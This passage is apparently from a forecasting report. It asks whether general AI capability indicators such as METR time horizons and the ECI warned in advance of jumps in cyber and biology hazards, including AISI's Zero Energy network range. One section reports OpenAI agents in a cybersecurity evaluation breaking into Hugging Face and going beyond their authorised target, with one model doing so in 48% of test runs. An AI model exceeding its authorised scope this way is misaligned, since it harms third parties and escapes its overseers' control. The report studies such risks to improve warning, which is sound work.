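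A line through the four models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, which doubles every 120 days, predicts a horizon of about nine hours for a model released on 5 February. Both versions of the Opus 4.6 estimate are higher than that, but both intervals start well below it, so the result does not meet the trend-break rule. It would meet the rule against METR's long-run trend, which doubles every 197 days and, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, predicts only 3.4 hours for February 2026. But METR had found o3 above the long-run trend ten months earlier, and few people were still using that trend to predict the next model. *METR Time Horizons*, written before the Opus 4.6 result, already put recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027.

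METR's staff did not present the result as a break. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for the winter describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Few tasks were hard enough to stop the model, so each one strongly affected the estimate. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that, according to METR's Joel Becker, adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to something like eight or 20 hours. Eight hours would have been slightly below the nine-hour line. Lee's article, published on 2 April, five days before the announcement, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

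Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR, did take it as a warning. By 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra had raised the January forecast for the end of 2026 from 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40, to more than 100. Cotra thought the 12-hour figure was too noisy to take literally and based the revision on the tasks themselves. METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

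Cotra read the indicator well, but it gave no specific warning about exploit development. The danger Cotra drew from it was that AI might fully automate AI research within the year. Cotra put the chance of this at around 10% and could no longer see a solid trend to rule it out. Someone responsible for protecting software could have read the post closely and found no reason to expect a jump in exploit development the following month.

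### Indices that stayed on trend

Two other general measures showed nothing unusual about Claude Opus 4.6. In January the best score on the public ECI was 154, and the index had been rising by about 15.5 points a year, which predicts about 157 for early February. *How good is Mythos?* gives Opus 4.6 a score of 155.2.

Anthropic's own version, which it calls the AECI, also had Opus 4.6 on its earlier trend and bent only with Mythos Preview. The slope ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic split the trend:

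| Split at | Earlier slope, points a year | Later slope, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The higher ratio comes from a later segment with only two models, released two months apart, so it mostly reflects the second model's much higher score. Anthropic also checked whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears, by refitting the index at each past release date with only the data available then. This is the right check for a replay, and most published trends lack it. The company still described the error bars for Mythos Preview as quite large, because few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model at that level, and a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have changed the score.

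Even a ratio of 1.86 is clearly above 1, so the result is a trend-break warning. But Anthropic published it in the system card on the day of the announcement, and nobody outside the company had seen the AECI before then. The lead time for this event is therefore zero, which makes the AECI a coincident indicator here.

The general jump looks smaller when measured outside Anthropic. Epoch AI had no official score for Mythos Preview in May, so *How good is Mythos?* estimated one from the benchmarks in the system card. The result was 160.4 or 161.5, depending on the benchmarks included, which is one or two months ahead of the trend for all companies. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* page, which has later values, gives an OpenAI model released on 5 March 2026 a score of 160. On the public index, Mythos Preview was therefore hardly ahead of a model released a month earlier. Part of the bend in the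 AECI may be Anthropic catching up with other companies, since that index compares Anthropic's models only with each other.

Claude Mythos Preview was a month or two ahead in general ability but about seven months ahead in exploit development, so even a forecaster who predicted the general trend exactly would have missed most of the jump.

### Forty-two days inside Anthropic

The system card also reports that early indications during training suggested the model would have very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was concerned enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, 42 days before the announcement.

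The table counts lead times to both dates. Negative numbers mean that the result came too late.

| Result | Published | Days before the announcement | Days before internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR: o3 above trend | 16 April 2025 | 356 | 314 |
| METR: Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours | 20 February 2026 | 46 | 4 |
| Anthropic: AECI slope ratio | 7 April 2026 | 0 | −42 |
| METR: first horizon for Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | −31 | −73 |

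If METR's result for Opus 4.6 were a warning, it would have come 46 days before the public heard of Claude Mythos Preview, but only four days before Anthropic's staff were using it. By then, the staff didn't need METR's chart because they could test the model directly. The indicator would have helped only people outside Anthropic, who could have learned from it roughly what insiders already knew in more detail.

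Outside the company, AISI also received the early version, and METR and Epoch AI tested the model before its release. Everyone else might have spent the six weeks of internal use preparing, but didn't know they should. Restricting the release made up for some of this lost time, because Project Glasswing's members could begin repairing their software before the general public, including attackers, had access to Mythos Preview. That advantage was short-lived for the early version's abilities, which GPT-5.5 roughly matched by early May.

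METR's o3 warning, in the first row, had nine days left in its one-year window when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The event therefore counts as a hit, with the longest lead time in the table, but it would have been a miss if Anthropic had waited ten more days. As with the jump on Cybench, it is a hit mostly because the trend-break rule is generous. The Opus 4.6 horizon, the candidate people were discussing in the weeks before the announcement, narrowly fails the rule.

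### An outlier or a faster trend

On 16 April, nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and conceded that it fell short of Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anthropic fitted a line to the AECI scores of the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which puts it about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above, less than a month ahead and well within the usual scatter.

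Opus 4.7 is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was a one-off, because Opus 4.7 may be a different kind of model. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the system card, attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its greater size. On that view, the Opus models continued on their earlier trend while the larger model was on a higher one. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances its human researchers made without significant help from AI, and declined to describe those advances publicly. Both explanations could be true.

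Opus 4.7 is an even poorer guide to progress in cyber ability. *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* quotes a statement from Anthropic that it experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's cyber skills. A low cyber score might reflect those experiments rather than the pace of progress.

Results from later models fit a one-time jump somewhat better than a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June, improved only modestly on cyber tests. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete an attack from start to finish, it succeeded in 36.7% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 is evidence for a lasting increase, because it came from a second company within weeks of Mythos Preview and was also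 above the cyber trend. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

If size explains much of the jump, that would help explain why extrapolation missed it. Extrapolating from a trend fitted to release dates means assuming that companies will keep scaling up their models at about the usual pace. When a company trains an unusually large model, the public may not find out until it is announced, whereas the company's own staff know before training begins.

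## May to December 2026: saturated indicators and harder cyber tests

On 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, METR added an early version of the model to its time-horizon chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By early September METR had added nothing further, and it still listed GPT-5.5 among the models without a measured time horizon. AISI had found GPT-5.5 well above the cyber trend, so the best-known general indicator had no measurement for one of the models that mattered most.

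### The 16-hour ceiling

METR (2026) explained in its winter progress report that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took human contractors eight hours or less. When a model solves nearly all of them, its results give very little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

Suppose the hardest tasks in a suite are ten that take 16 hours each, and the slope β is 0.87, as in the first worked example. If a model solves a share s of the ten, its fitted horizon is about 16 · (s / (1 − s))^(1/0.87) hours.

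| 16-hour tasks solved | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 42 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 79 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 200 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No finite value |

One extra success can more than double the estimate. METR fits the curve to all its tasks, which steadies the estimate somewhat, but the long tasks still affect the best models' scores most. METR (2026) had already noted in March that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the task suite saturated.

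The ceiling affects the two warning rules differently. The trend line through the four models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 reaches 16 hours on 15 May 2026, a week after METR posted its notice. From then on, any model above that line was also above the range that METR considered reliable. The trend already predicted "more than 16 hours" for the next leading model, so the time horizon could not produce a trend-break warning until METR had longer tasks.

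Forecasters can keep extrapolating for a while without new measurements, but they can't check whether the trend still holds. If the longest time horizon grew from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February at METR's January doubling times of 89, 131 or 197 days, it would reach about 62, 36 or 25 hours respectively by 3 September, around when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Some people filled the gap by converting ECI scores, which kept rising, into time horizons. A converted horizon is only the ECI in different units, so it adds no independent evidence. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also disputes that such figures describe real work. Naam found that, at an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's.

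### METR's longer tasks

On 20 November, METR published a new task suite that includes some open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

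A working week is about 40 hours, near the middle of the range that the January doubling times predict for September. Four more months of growth at the new rate would give a horizon of about 85 hours at the end of the year. That is far above the 24 hours Ajeya Cotra forecast in January and a little below the revised forecast of more than 100. These are good forecasts for a measure that had been out of range for half a year.

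The new rate also lies between METR's January estimates of 2.9 months (since 2024) and 4.3 months (since 2023). The update therefore reported a continuing trend rather than warning of a break.

Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. One reason is cost. Few people can be hired to spend a week on a test task, and the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in human times, as large as the usual difference between two people, moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a 3.6-month doubling time, that is more than four months of progress. If the estimates for the new, longer tasks are off by that much and the older timings are not, switching suites could create a false break in the trend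 or hide a real one.

The other reason is that much valuable work has no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results good enough to use. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, and METR calls its performance "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model was clearly below the bar. METR has few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how fast models will improve on them.

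As a hazard warning, the horizon is therefore most informative about work that a program can score. This usually includes breaking into a computer system but excludes growing cells in a laboratory.

### Zero Energy

The next cyber event came from a test that AISI had designed to be much harder than its earlier ranges. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy as a simulated company network with no intentionally planted route to compromise. The design had been through threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) and a security review. A model has to find its own way in and then use it. In many cyber tests the designers plant a weakness, so the solver knows there is one to find.

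The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that AISI designed the network with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and that experts spent five months building it. AISI expected the test to remain unbeaten for some time.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the results for the three models that AISI tested, all from OpenAI.

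| Model | Runs in which it solved the range |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the versions the public can use. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error makes the result harder to interpret, though if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, it still fell short.

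Twelve successes in twelve runs put the true success rate above about 74%, with 95% confidence, and eleven in eleven put it above about 72%. The test therefore can't distinguish the two Astra models or show whether a later model is better than either. Zero Energy went from its lowest possible score to its highest between one OpenAI model and the next, so it reached its ceiling the first time AISI used it, and there were no intermediate scores from which to draw a trend.

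As with AISI's earlier ranges, the first solution of Zero Energy counts as an event. It is dated to GPT-6 Astra's release, about 3 September, and AISI published the result 89 days later. But Claude Mythos 5, which came out on 9 June and which AISI did not test, may also have been able to solve the range. If so, the event happened 86 days earlier.

### Which indicator pointed to GPT-6 Astra

The table compares general scores for GPT-6 Astra (the OpenAI model that failed Zero Energy) and Claude Fable 5.1, which was already available when GPT-6 Astra came out. The ECI figures are from Lee. The other two indices are from *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models.

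| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 162 | 166 | 164 |
| ECI, software engineering only | – | 164 | 167 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 61 | 66 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | about 65 | 67 | 70 |
| Zero Energy | Never solved | Solved in 11 of 11 | Not tested |

Of the four measures, only the overall ECI ranks GPT-6 Astra first, and that lead coincides with a record score of 170 in mathematics. Someone using the other three to decide which model to worry about would have chosen Claude Fable 5.1. That choice might have been right, since nobody has published a Zero Energy result for Claude Fable 5.1.

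The comparison between the two OpenAI models is more informative. They tie on the Intelligence Index, so a forecaster who relied on it and knew that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed would have expected GPT-6 Astra to fail too. On the ECI, GPT-6 Astra scores four points higher, which is about three months of progress at the rate of 15.5 points a year. The ECI therefore ranks the two models in the right order, but a four-point gap gives no reason to expect one model to fail every attempt and the other to succeed at every one.

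The score of 166 was not surprising either. The best model in January had scored 154, and the usual rate of increase would have brought the record to about 164 by early September. GPT-6 Astra was less than two months ahead of that trend. Even a much higher score would have come too late to warn of this event.

The scores don't measure how efficiently the models use tokens. In the coding tests, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol with a third as many tokens. AISI had found on an earlier range that models complete more steps when they can use more tokens, so a model that needs fewer tokens for each step should get further with the same number of tokens. Efficiency may therefore explain part of the jump, though probably not all of it.

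GPT-6.2 Astra shows the same weakness in software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, but found it poor at software engineering. METR's horizon relies heavily on software tasks, so it might have understated this model's ability even if it had included enough long tasks. GDPx is not a fully general indicator either, because cybersecurity is one of its fields, and its results came out only five days before AISI's.

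The clearest public sign was a score on a test of hazardous capability. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the tests on which Claude Mythos Preview had stood out in the spring. Defenders who read it had a warning almost three months before AISI's report, but none before the model's release. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) did not appear until the Zero Energy results did.

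Naam's real-work figures would have been a worse guide to cyber ability than the indicators they were used to criticise. Faisal reports them as an 80% horizon of about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Anyone who took these as the true measure of AI ability would hardly have expected a model to break into a hardened network in every completed run. The figures may well be accurate for research work, where a person has to judge the result.

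### A miss under one rule and a hit under the other

Zero Energy is a miss under the extrapolation rule. Nobody published a forecast for it based on a general indicator, and nobody can reconstruct one, because the only lower result, GPT-5.6 Sol's, became public on the same day as the successes.

This counts as a hit under the trend-break rule because the warning from Anthropic's 7 April slope ratio, calculated with its internal version of the ECI, was still in effect. METR's o3 warning had expired in April.

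| Result | Published | Days before GPT-6 Astra's release | Days before AISI's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: its index is rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before | 7 April | 149 | 238 |
| METR: the same index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | 5 November | −63 | 26 |
| METR: horizons on the new suite | 20 November | −78 | 11 |

If Claude Mythos 5 could already have solved the range in June, the lead time falls from 149 days to 63.

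This hit deserves little credit because a bend in an index of Anthropic's own progress is an odd warning about OpenAI. An Epoch AI analysis, public by June, came closer to a useful warning. It found faster progress on three general measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A program can also check whether many cyberattacks worked, so a careful reader could have ranked cyber among the abilities most likely to jump. But the analysis did not name cyber or give a date.

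The November result matters more for the question, left open in the spring, of whether Claude Mythos Preview was an isolated jump or the start of faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on several more models. Its estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration, reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), is nearly the same as the lower of Anthropic's April ratios. The interval is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

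dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, also fits the same points quite well. In both cases progress stayed faster than before, so the April warning was probably not an artefact of one unusual model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, between the METR notice and the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR later investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

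No general indicator had warned of anything like it. METR's chart had no new entries, and Anthropic's April result was still an unresolved warning but concerned another company's models. Cyber tests had shown since the spring that leading models could carry out long attacks, so the ability itself should not have been a surprise. The tests had not measured whether agents would stay within the limits of their assignment.

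General indicators also don't measure whether a model will go beyond its authorised target, and a higher score need not mean a greater danger of this. After the incident, OpenAI built a test for this behaviour using difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond its target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scores four points higher on the ECI but never did so in the test.

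## Hits, misses and false alarms across the record

Five jumps in hazardous capabilities can be dated between February 2024 and September 2026, two on virology troubleshooting and three on cyberattack tests. Autonomous replication has no agreed crossing date. For each jump, the table shows each general indicator's first trend-break warning still open on the day the model was released. Both warnings in the ECI column come from Anthropic's own version of the index.

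| Event | Date | Time horizon: first warning | ECI: first warning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model outscores the median virologist | February 2024 | None (not yet published) | None (not yet published) | Miss |
| A model matches the best virology team | 16 April 2025 | Same day (0 days) | None (not yet published) | Miss; time horizon coincident |
| Autonomous replication, 2023 definition | None by February 2026 | – | – | Censored |
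| Cybench record far above its old trend | 24 November 2025 | 16 April 2025 (222 days) | None | Hit for time horizon |
| Claude Mythos Preview's jump in exploit development | 7 April 2026 | 16 April 2025 (356 days) | Same day (0 days) | Hit for time horizon; ECI coincident |
| First solution of Zero Energy | 3 September 2026 | None open | 7 April 2026 (149 days) | Hit for ECI |

Nobody published an extrapolation warning for any of the five, so all five are misses under that rule.

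The trend-break rule has three hits in five events, but only if a warning from either indicator counts. The time horizon alone has two hits, and the ECI alone has one. If we exclude events that happened before each indicator existed, the time horizon has two hits in four events and the ECI has one in three.

Each of the two indicators behind these hits rose at the same time as one jump, too late to warn of it, and counts as a hit because it rose before a later jump. METR placed o3 above trend on the day OpenAI released it, and o3 was also the model that matched the best virology team. Anthropic published its steeper slope on the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

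### Above-trend results and what followed

Finding false alarms requires checking what followed each above-trend result on the general indicators, including results that narrowly failed the rule. A list of jumps in hazardous capabilities leaves them out, because a false alarm has no jump after it.

| Published | Result | Trend-break warning? | Days to next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | METR: o3 is above the long-run trend | Yes | 222 |
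| 14 July 2025 | METR: horizons have doubled about every four months since 2024 | Borderline (separate rates, no ratio) | 133 |
| 29 January 2026 | METR: horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024 | Borderline (separate rates, no ratio) | 68 |
| 20 February 2026 | METR: Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours | No (interval starts below the recent trend) | 46 |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic: its index is rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before | Yes | 149 |
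| 5 November 2026 | METR: the same index is rising 1.9 times as fast | Yes | Open until 5 November 2027 |
| 11 November 2026 | Epoch AI: Claude Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend | Yes | Open until 11 November 2027 |

An event followed each of the two warnings old enough to judge and each of the three weaker candidates. If the January rates counted as a warning, Zero Energy would also be a hit for the time horizon, with 217 days' notice.

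There are no false alarms here, but twelve-month warnings could hardly have produced any in this period, because the longest wait between events from 16 April 2025 to 3 September 2026 was 222 days. Twelve-month warnings issued on random dates would have had a perfect record too, and shorter windows are a harder test.

| Window | Random dates followed by an event in time | o3 warning | Anthropic's April warning |
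|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18% | False alarm | False alarm |
| 90 days | 53% | False alarm | False alarm |
| 180 days | 92% | False alarm | Hit |
| 365 days | 100% | Hit | Hit |

With a 90-day window, a random date does better than either real warning. The wait for the next jump tends to be longest just after a jump, which is when an indicator that moves at the same time as the jumps gives its warnings. If the Cybench jump were dated from Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, the o3 warning would be a hit with a 180-day window but still a miss with a 90-day window.

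The absence of false alarms also depends on how many hazard tests exist, since each new test is another chance for an event.

A calm reading of the general indicators was no more reliable. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published on 20 August 2025, estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. It concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. The Cybench record came 96 days after the post, which gave a reasonable view of software progress and made no claim about hazards.

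Trend breaks are rare partly because time-horizon estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) described error bars of about a factor of two in each direction as typical, with wider ones for newer models. If the whole interval must lie above the trend, a typical model needs twice the predicted horizon, which puts it four months ahead of trend at a 120-day doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimate of 289 minutes and a lower bound of 109, would have had to be 1.4 doublings ahead, or more than five months. Claude Mythos Preview was only a month or two ahead of trend on Epoch's general index, and a lead of that size in time horizon would not normally trigger a warning.

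Luck and the scale itself can both create an apparent break from the trend. METR's log lists about twenty models from o3 to Claude Mythos Preview. If each had an independent 0.6% chance of appearing as far above trend as o3 did, the chance that at least one would is about 11%. Fithian found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. The best models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the faster growth since 2024 may reflect an easy stretch of the scale. This is less of a problem for the o3 result, because o3's time horizon was already well over an hour.

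A controlled experiment shows that an alarm's hit rate means little without cases in which the ability never appears. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small language models and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. The alarm was the growth of an internal component that attends to the previous token. It preceded the ability in all 30 runs where the ability appeared, by a median of 975 training steps, and never went off in 10 runs whose training data gave the model no reason to learn the ability. Howe then built an artificial language in which the component was useful for another purpose. The same rule gave false alarms in all 10 runs where the ability could not develop.

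The experiment also included a coincident indicator, a rule based on training loss (the model's prediction error). It ranked the runs by timing as well as the internal component did, but its median lead was only 50 steps.

These were small models with a known precursor, so the numbers don't carry over to the leading models, but the same difficulty arises there. Since METR began publishing time horizons, every twelve-month period in which general ability rose has been followed by a hazard event.

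### An extrapolation alarm that never switches off

Extrapolation can produce an even higher hit rate with even less information. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 120 days. In a year it doubles 365 / 120 = 3.04 times and becomes 2^3.04 = 8.2 times as long. A one-year extrapolation would then trigger a warning for every hazard whose estimated horizon is between today's horizon and 8.2 times today's.

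The alarm stops only when the next hazard-test level is more than 8.2 times today's horizon. If the levels are at 2, 4, 8, 16 hours and so on, at least three are always within that range. As models pass the lowest one, another enters at the top. With METR's January doubling times, the range extends to 3.6 times today's horizon on the trend since 2019, 6.9 times since 2023 and 17 times since 2024, so faster growth produces more warnings at once.

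Someone who applied this rule every day, and renewed each warning until the event came, would miss an event only by overestimating its horizon more than 8.2-fold. But any underestimate would make the first warning a false alarm, because that warning comes exactly twelve months before the predicted date and the event arrives after that date. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, about half of the first warnings are false, even though the hit rate may be close to 100%.

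Large errors are realistic, because Peters found that cyber horizons were about a tenth as long as software horizons. A forecaster who assumed the two were equal would have expected each cyber event 3.3 doublings too early, or about 13 months at this rate.

A fixed trigger doesn't warn constantly, but someone has to set it at the right level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, give the example of AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own. METR's November estimate was about one working week, so this trigger would not have fired for any of the five events. Sarma and colleagues proposed it as a reason to reconsider forecasts of artificial general intelligence. It may work well for that purpose, but it would have come too late to warn of cyberattacks.

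No threshold on a general measure of ability will catch every hazard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores.

### Precautionary declarations

AI companies also raise alarms about their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent a "High" rating for biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex a "High" rating for cyber in February 2026, both as precautions.

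Neither warning rule covers these declarations, because the companies relied mainly on hazard tests and were describing finished models, not predicting future events. It would also be unfair to call a declaration a false alarm because no disaster followed. A company can be right that it can't rule out a danger that turns out not to exist.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to checking the biology declarations. It found that language models did not help novices complete the core tasks. This is some evidence that the companies acted early, but the trial was too small to show that they were wrong to act.

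A warning that prompts developers to prevent misuse can also look like a false alarm. Suppose developers respond to ten warnings with safeguards. Misuse would otherwise have followed six of the warnings, but the safeguards prevent five of those cases. An outsider sees one case of misuse after ten warnings and calculates that 90% were false alarms, when the true figure was 40%. Sarma and colleagues list this effect of forecasts on the outcomes being predicted among the obstacles to validating forecasts.

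Safeguards affect test scores less than real attacks, because evaluators can switch the safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy. But refusals and changes in training can still lower scores. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its replication runs, and Anthropic experimented with reducing Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training. If a developer removes a dangerous ability before release, outside testers may never see the event that would have confirmed the warning.

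### Error bounds with so few events

With so few events, the true hit rate could be almost anything. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval shows the range of rates that fit a count reasonably well. At its lower end, a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. At its upper end, a result no better than the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. For two hits in three events, the ends solve these equations:

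3p² − 2p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 9%

1 − p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 99%

If a warning system misses none of three events, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate p extends up to 71%, the solution to (1 − p)³ = 0.025. A perfect record on three events is therefore compatible with a system that misses most events.

| What to count | Hits | 95% range for the true hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trend breaks, all five events | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
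| Trend breaks, after merging related events | 2 of 3 | 9% to 99% |
| Trend breaks, cyber events only | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Extrapolation warnings, all five events | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |

The merged count treats the two virology events as one because they come from the same test. It also treats the Cybench jump and Claude Mythos Preview as one event because both hits rely on the o3 warning, so if o3 was above the trend by luck, both hits were luck too. The merged count is probably the fairest of the four.

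The last row mostly reflects how rarely anyone has made such a forecast, so it does not show how well extrapolation would work if people tried it regularly. Sarma and colleagues say that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check its methods.

A single date can change these results. If Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview ten days later, the first row would have two hits out of five, with a range of 5% to 85%.

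Events from the same model release provide overlapping evidence. Claude Mythos Preview's results on AISI's cyber ranges and on the exploit tests came from the same training and followed the same warning. Counting each as a separate hit would narrow the uncertainty interval without adding much evidence.

A standard correction divides the number of events by 1 + (m − 1) · ρ, where m is the number of events per release and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Suppose an analyst counts twelve hits in twelve events, four from each of three releases. If the events were independent, the lower bound on the hit rate would be 74%. With a correlation of 0.5, the twelve events count as only 4.8 independent events, and the lower bound falls to about 46%. If events from the same release always have the same outcome, there are only three independent observations and the lower bound is 29%.

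None of these ranges accounts for uncertainty about which results should count as events. The Cybench jump is the most debatable, because nobody had set a score of 82% as a danger level beforehand.

### How much lead time is enough

The three hits had lead times of 222, 356 and 149 days. How useful those lead times are depends on what someone has to do before the event.

Google DeepMind's policy sets critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without protective measures. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* committed the company to designing early-warning tests with an adequate "safety buffer" to cover the gap between rounds of testing. According to *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, those rounds take place at least every sixfold increase in computing power or every three months of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing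 model. The company later added alert thresholds, scores that indicate a model may reach a critical level before the next round.

The buffer also has to leave time to act. Phuong, a DeepMind researcher, explained in *Dangerous Capability Evals* that the tests should trigger some time before an ability becomes critical, and that the company has committed to adding safeguards once the tests trigger.

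Anthropic's April 2026 warning did not identify which hazard to expect. A developer who took it seriously would have needed another round of hazard tests to find out. With tests every three months, that could have taken 90 of the 149 days of lead time, leaving 59 days for safeguards. If Claude Mythos 5 could already solve Zero Energy in June, the lead time was only 63 days and might have run out before the next round of tests.

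Two months of lead time may be enough to turn on existing safeguards, but probably not to develop new ones. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against practices from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, which makes it hard to tell how much lead time the companies need. They also recommended adding safety margins to the thresholds, because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly.

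On some tests, an alert threshold cannot include a safety margin. GPT-5.6 Sol was only about three months behind GPT-6 Astra on the ECI but never solved Zero Energy, so to trigger three months before the crossing, an alert threshold would have had to be set at a score of zero.

A hazard test with intermediate scores can give warning before a model reaches the critical level. According to Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as quoted by the website ConductAtlas, both that model and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. By Google's own measure, the alert therefore came at least one release ahead of any critical result. It was based on hazard tests, without a general indicator.

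General indicators may be more useful for setting the size of the buffer. DeepMind allows for testing more often or changing the alert threshold if progress speeds up. If a company starts to progress 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a buffer that used to last 90 days will last about 47. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3 times, it would last about 69 days, and at the high end, 3 times, it would last 30.

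Lower thresholds also give earlier warning. DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to spot less extreme risks sooner, according to the April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Lower thresholds are also likely to produce more alarms that no severe event follows.

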